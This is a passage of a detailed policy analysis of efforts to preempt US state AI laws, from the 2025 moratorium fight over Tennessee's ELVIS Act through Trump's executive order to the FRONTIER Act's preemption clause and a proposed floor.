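Music brought Blackburn into the opposition, and other Republicans were willing to follow her. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he was waiting to see whether Cruz and Blackburn could "find a resolution". Lummis said that if the ELVIS Act was safe, she would probably stay with Cruz. A Tennessee music law now mattered to senators from states with much smaller music industries. Cruz also rewrote his text to satisfy Blackburn, which he would hardly have done unless he needed her vote or the votes of senators watching her.

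But music can't explain why the deal fell apart, because the deal's exemption named likeness laws. If Blackburn had cared only about music, she could have asked for a cleaner exemption. The loudest opponents on June 30 were child-safety groups, and only four of the roughly 130 signatories to the joint letter have names that identify them as music organizations. Blackburn usually spoke of children and creators together, and when she gave up the deal she said the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

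Republican governors probably had more influence on the party's senators than any industry did. Seventeen Republican governors (2025), a majority of the party's governors, asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove the provision. Sixteen of their states had two Republican senators, so 32 of the 53 Republicans in the Senate, including the majority leader, John Thune, came from a state whose governor had made the request.

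The letter's examples came from Arkansas, which had passed laws on AI copyright, likeness and sexual images, and Utah, which requires companies to disclose their use of AI. Tennessee's Bill Lee, who had signed the ELVIS Act, was one of the 17 governors behind the letter, but there is nothing in it about music or broadband. The governors objected to losing the power to legislate. A theory about industries does not easily explain this fight, because the states were themselves a well-organized interest group defending their own authority.

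Most state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, though the amendment's two sponsors give different counts. Blackburn (2025) counted 37 in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, while Cantwell's side counted 40 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Unions probably changed few votes, because the Democrats they usually influence already opposed the moratorium. Conservative activists had better access to the undecided senators. Republicans who distrusted technology companies heard arguments against the moratorium from Bannon, the Heritage Foundation and Christian family groups. Axios (2025) also reports that some Republicans disliked the moratorium's threat to popular internet grants.

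The proposed moratorium threatened state laws on children's safety, robocalls and singers' voices. People who opposed it to defend those laws also ended up protecting laws on frontier AI, though few of them mentioned frontier AI. A moratorium limited to laws on catastrophic risk would have had few of these opponents.

### Why the music industry wanted a federal law of its own

The record labels opposed the ban, which would have removed protections against voice cloning without replacing them. They were not defending state power for its own sake, since they were also lobbying for a federal likeness law that would override some state laws.

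Blackburn, Tillis and two Democrats introduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025 (U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025)). It would give everyone in the country a right to control digital copies of their voice and visual likeness. Blackburn called the ELVIS Act the "first generation" of this bill, and said that states needed their own protections until Congress passed something "federally preemptive" (Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025)). Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, similarly said after the vote that federal and state governments both had a critical role.

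A federal right is worth more to the labels than a Tennessee one because it would apply in states that have no voice law. They would also lose little in Tennessee. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the bill would block future state laws on digital replicas but preserve claims under state law as it stood on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in 2024, so it would survive, but no state could pass a stricter law in 2027.

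New York's 2025 law on AI-generated performers in advertising came after the cutoff date. Byte Back considers it an open question how the two would interact, because New York's law only requires disclosure and covers performers who do not resemble any real person.

The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act has supporters who fought each other in Nashville over the ELVIS Act's exemptions. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists endorsements from the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA, the Motion Picture Association and YouTube. The federal bill excludes certain uses that the First Amendment protects and gives everyone a single rule for new cases. An industry willingly accepts this kind of preemption because Congress would replace state law with a rule the industry helped shape.

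The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026 (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). On September 30, Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). His objection supports Blackburn's 2025 argument. If the moratorium had become law, artists would have lost state protections while waiting for a federal one, which Congress still had not passed more than a year later.

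### The second attempt, in the defense bill

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to this bill because it nearly always passes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said on November 17 that party leaders were circulating draft text for the ban. The next day, Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

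This route was harder than the first because the defense bill, unlike a reconciliation bill, needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the idea "a poison pill". On November 26 a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose it (Rep. Matsui's office (2025)).

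Scalise had not released a text when the fight began, so no senator could point to an exemption for a particular state's law. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights advocate quoted in Quinlan's report, said that prominent Republicans such as Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson had done little to promote the idea.

In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the failure to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Bannon's wing of the Republican Party and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders. It does not mention the music industry, which may still have lobbied quietly, but by then the opposition seems to have been strong enough to win without depending on a senator from Tennessee.

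According to Transformer, these groups united because neither attempt came with a serious federal standard. Even some of the industry's allies concluded that one was needed. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, endorsed a framework late in the fight that people would have considered too expansive six months earlier. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that same month, without waiting for Congress to negotiate a federal standard.

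## Which state laws would current federal measures block?

By early December 2026, no federal measure had overridden any state AI law. The bill most likely to do so, the FRONTIER Act, would block most of the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would not block Tennessee's voice law or Colorado's law on automated decisions. In exchange, it would impose duties on frontier developers that are stricter in most respects than those in the state laws.

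### What President Trump's order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, soon after Republican leaders gave up on putting a ban on state AI laws in the defense bill. The order gives jobs to several parts of the executive branch:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force of lawyers with no other job than fighting state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
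- States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to part of the broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use. The part at stake is the "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after a state has paid for its internet connections.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws.
- White House advisers had to draft a statute for Congress to pass that would override state AI laws.

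Under the order, the advisers could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or rules on how state governments buy and use AI. They could also exempt "other topics as shall be determined". The named exemptions do not cover laws on catastrophic risk or on voice and likeness, even though Senator Blackburn had made an issue of voice and likeness laws only months earlier.

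On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework recommending that Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy organization EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". About a week later, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the December order, according to Murphy's office (*Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill had little chance of passing.

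### Why an order can't cancel a state law

A federal statute can override state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which can override state law only with power Congress has given them. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote a few days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He was right about the order itself, but agencies can still use their existing powers to pressure states.

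To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The order gives the task force staff but no new legal arguments. Its best-known case so far challenged Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced the law, leaving the court little to decide.

Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can withhold a state's broadband money over its AI laws only if a statute allows that condition. A state that lost money could point out that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a very similar condition. A court might give that vote little weight, since refusing to pass a new law doesn't change what existing law allows.

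On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The theory is that federal law bans deceptive practices, and a state that made a company change a model's accurate answers to avoid unequal results between groups would be forcing the company to mislead its users.

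Courts usually find this kind of conflict only if a company can't obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. An employer whose résumé software favored applicants from certain neighborhoods could often fix the problem by removing home addresses from the data, which wouldn't have to mislead anyone. Courts also don't have to accept an agency's opinion about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its labeling rules displaced state lawsuits.

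Colorado has also dropped the main provision that the FTC's argument targeted, a 2024 duty to prevent discrimination. Its replacement law mostly requires notices and human review. The argument doesn't work well against a catastrophic-risk law either, because publishing a safety framework doesn't require a company to change what its model tells users.

At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. States had kept legislating in the meantime. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly defying the president's warnings, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 a few weeks later.

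### The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired the ban with federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess developers.

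The scope of the proposed freeze depended on what counts as development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, interpreted the freeze as covering every state law that regulates models before deployment. In the group's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie wrote that laws protecting artists, civil rights and children online were at stake.

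That seems exaggerated for Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Most of it concerns what people do with a copied voice, such as publishing a fake song, and a freeze on development rules would not obviously cover that. The rule against supplying tools for imitating a particular person comes closer to regulating development, but it applies when someone makes a tool available. The group had a better case on California's law requiring companies to disclose their training data, which can help artists find out whether companies used their work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden that law.

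The Examiner also reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

### What Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, although 11 had cleared committee that summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

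Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in these areas, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines at length:

- **Risk transparency:** what a developer discloses about how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them, and what its models can do that bears on them.
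- **Auditing and verification:** outside checks on how a developer handles catastrophic risks, including any requirement to get a certificate or approval before releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting:** reports from a developer to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

Section 9(c) still lets states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The section has no expiration date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years.

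The word "new" in Section 9(b) could be read in two ways. A company would say that SB 53's obligations are new because nobody had them before the state created them. California could answer that the section affects only obligations that states create after the federal act. The company's reading is stronger because the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors' summary also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong.

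On a plain reading, though, parts of those laws would survive. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which is separate from developer disclosures, audits and incident reports. Illinois's copy of that protection should also survive.

A much stricter kind of law might also survive. SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and Section 9(a) doesn't list flat bans of this kind. Section 9(b) would therefore block a state from requiring companies to publish their safety plans, but apparently not from banning the release of unreasonably risky models. A developer could still argue that the federal act implicitly displaces such a ban, since it creates its own way to stop dangerous models. The outcome of that argument would matter for the mandatory safety standards that Governor Newsom is pursuing in California.

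The incident clause, by contrast, covers more than catastrophic risk. If a state required companies that build AI for diagnosing patients to report dangerous errors to its health department, a company could argue that the act bars the requirement, because those errors are safety incidents involving an AI model. A hospital that trained its own diagnostic model would also count as a developer, since the definition includes anyone who trains a model "for internal use". Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. Congress could fix this by limiting the clause to catastrophic harm.

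### Are the federal duties weaker or stronger than the state ones?

The duties in the July bill are mostly stronger. The table compares them with the enacted state laws.

| Provision | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Size test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years |
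| Theft of a model's weights | Must report only if someone is hurt | Must report within 72 hours |
| Yearly audit of compliance | Illinois only, from 2028 | Yes, starting within a year |
| Outside assessment of whether precautions are adequate | No | At least every six months, for the biggest developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No | Yes, for the commerce secretary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
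| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | No |

In the earlier example of the stolen model, the developer learns of the theft on March 10. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to report by March 13, while none of the three states would get a report before November. The federal bill would therefore undo the narrow definition of an incident that California adopted in 2025 and the other two states copied. The maximum federal fine for reporting 100 days late would be $100 million.

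The definition of catastrophic risk is also wider, because it includes expert help with a cyber weapon. California's legislators had removed assistance with cyberattacks from SB 53. The audit clause closely follows the Illinois one, including the test of whether the developer has "substantially complied" and the permission to ban note-taking.

The assessments go further than the Illinois audit because the assessor judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore accept a fairly large risk from a model expected to lead to medical breakthroughs, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

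The emergency power is the biggest difference from the state laws. It would work like this:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An independent assessor who discovers such a risk has to refer it within 72 hours.
2. The secretary gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. A provisional order can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. It normally lapses after 45 days, and the developer can ask for an expedited hearing.
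4. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making a fresh finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. California's governor vetoed a milder ban on dangerous models in 2024, and New York's governor had one removed through negotiations in 2025.

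One weakness of the July bill is that it drops the June draft's title protecting whistleblowers across the whole industry, according to the GreaterWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. It lets members of the public report incidents confidentially but does not stop companies from firing employees who do. Engineers in California and Illinois could still rely on state law, if it survives, but engineers elsewhere might have no such protection.

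The new official in charge of AI security at the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the act would cover fewer of those models, and only Congress could lower the threshold. A developer that spends huge sums but has no sales, such as the startup Safe Superintelligence, would also be exempt from the heavier duties, as it is under state law.

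State law would also stop applying before most federal duties began. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its rules on safety frameworks, but a large developer would have until March 1, 2028, to publish the federally required framework and arrange its first audit. The department would have until August 28, 2027, to write rules for licensing assessors. If it licensed the first one in January 2028, the biggest developers would not need to hire an assessor until January 2029. During the first year, companies' existing frameworks would probably stay online, but no government could fine a company for violating its own framework. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties start.

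### What a floor would change

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that calls for floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but leave more protective ones in force. The full text had not yet been released, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The table applies each federal proposal to six state measures. The floor column assumes the federal duties stay as they were in July. The order column shows only whether the order's named exemptions would protect a law from the statute that Trump asked his advisers to draft, so "Not exempt" doesn't mean the order blocks the law.

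| State measure | Order's named exemptions | June draft | Section 9(b) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Not exempt | Mostly survives; rule on tools uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Not exempt, except perhaps for state agencies | Notices survive; developers' paperwork uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| California, SB 53 | Not exempt | Mostly frozen for three years | Blocked, except whistleblower protection | Mostly gives way |
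| New York, RAISE Act | Not exempt | Mostly frozen for three years | Blocked | Mostly gives way |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not exempt | Mostly frozen for three years | Blocked, except whistleblower protection | Mostly gives way, since the federal audit is similar |
| Massachusetts, Senate proposal | Not exempt | Mostly frozen for three years | Audits and evaluations blocked | Evaluations probably survive |

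Letting states exceed the July bill's requirements would make little difference to the catastrophic-risk laws they have already passed, because the bill is stricter than those laws on most points. It would matter much more for future laws. A Massachusetts proposal would require evaluations every 120 days and cover smaller companies than the federal assessments would. New York's new office also has the power to write stricter reporting rules, which Section 9(b) would block.

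It can be hard to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. For example, a state might require incident reports within 48 hours, but only after an injury. Its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but it would not cover the theft on March 10. Federal health privacy rules under HIPAA already leave stricter state laws in place, and the comparison is made provision by provision. If the FRONTIER Act did the same, a state could keep its faster deadline without weakening the federal definition. Comparing whole laws would be messier, because one weak clause could get an otherwise strict law blocked entirely.

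In Trahan's state of Massachusetts, the state Senate passed its AI evaluations on July 24, the day after she introduced a bill that would have blocked them. Americans for Responsible Innovation had run ads there in June urging her to drop preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The floor would address that criticism, but the election result could explain the timing equally well.

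### Does federal preemption spare laws with organized supporters?

Under Section 9(b), state laws with well-organized supporters survive more intact. Singers keep their voice protections and parents keep state laws on children and AI, but the laws that protect everyone from an AI disaster lose most of their content. After the 2025 moratorium failed, a sponsor had an obvious reason to avoid changes that might lead the Nashville music industry or child-safety groups to oppose the bill again.

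But much of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that the bill regulates catastrophic risk and so overrides state law on catastrophic risk. Colorado's law survives the bill, although its main beneficiaries, rejected job applicants and tenants, are about as hard to organize as any group. The order differs from the bill in that it leaves voice laws out of its named exemptions, and the government's first lawsuit against a state AI law challenged Colorado's rules on discrimination.

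The measures proposed in 2025 would have freed developers from state rules and required nothing in return. The July bill would replace three similar state laws with one stricter federal law and protect developers from more state rules on the same subjects. How good a deal that is for them depends on how strict they expect the states to become.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint article that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50" and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They are right that state laws leave gaps, especially on confidential incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could opt in to receive these reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would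 pause the state's case.

Supporters also want to spare developers from complying with many different laws. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The patchwork is still small, since three states have frontier AI laws and those laws share most of their wording. But it could grow quickly if California and Massachusetts adopt different testing rules.

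LawAI, the institute whose lawyers criticized the Blackburn–Cruz deal, makes a separate argument for a federal statute. It described an earlier government intervention against an AI company as a scramble that relied on improvised and legally doubtful powers, with "no due process for the affected company". A statute would tell officials what they may do in an emergency and give the company a hearing. States can't easily fill that role because they lack the federal government's intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programs.

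The July bill also has support outside industry, including an endorsement from Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit. When announcing this, the sponsors said Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

### The case against it

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would turn today's state rules from a floor into "a federal ceiling". He also said state lawmakers had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The FRONTIER Act supports part of his argument, since its sponsors took much of it from state laws. If Congress had frozen state laws in 2025, the Illinois audit clause would probably not have existed for them to copy.

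Carson acknowledged that the July version addressed some of the group's concerns. He still objected that preemption starts immediately, that the market for assessors will take years to develop, and that preemption never expires. The last objection seems the most serious. If the federal rules become outdated, Congress would have to pass another law before states could act on those subjects again, and it has passed very little AI legislation so far.

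Enforcement would also depend on the administration in office, which is a further concern for opponents of preemption. The commerce secretary could decide never to issue an emergency order, and a department could be slow to license assessors. State attorneys general could still sue over missing reports, but they couldn't order a developer to stop using a model.

The sponsors' point about zip codes supports a federal floor as well as it supports full preemption, since someone in Ohio would get the federal protections either way. Full preemption also protects developers from stricter state laws, and its supporters have to argue that this benefit is worth losing ideas that states might come up with later. Developers could reply that under a floor, the strictest state would in practice write the rules for the whole country, even if it wrote them badly.

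### What changes in January

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it.

Republican leaders will no longer be able to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget or defense bill, as they tried to do twice in 2025. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which AI bills get a hearing. A ban on state laws without federal safeguards is therefore very unlikely to pass. But some Democrats, including Peters, have supported replacing state rules with a uniform national standard, so preemption could return in that form.

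Trump will still be president, and his order doesn't need Congress's approval. The task force can keep suing states, and the FTC can finalize its statement. A Democratic Congress could pass the GUARDRAILS Act, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will probably need some Republican support to pass it at all.

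Trahan also has to persuade Republicans, and a president who asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, to accept a floor. Developers supported the July bill mainly because it would protect them from stricter state laws, which a floor would not do. They might still back a bill with a floor to gain a clear federal process, or because they expect something harsher after the next incident. If the two parties can't agree, state laws will stay in force, and legislators in California and Massachusetts can keep adding to them.
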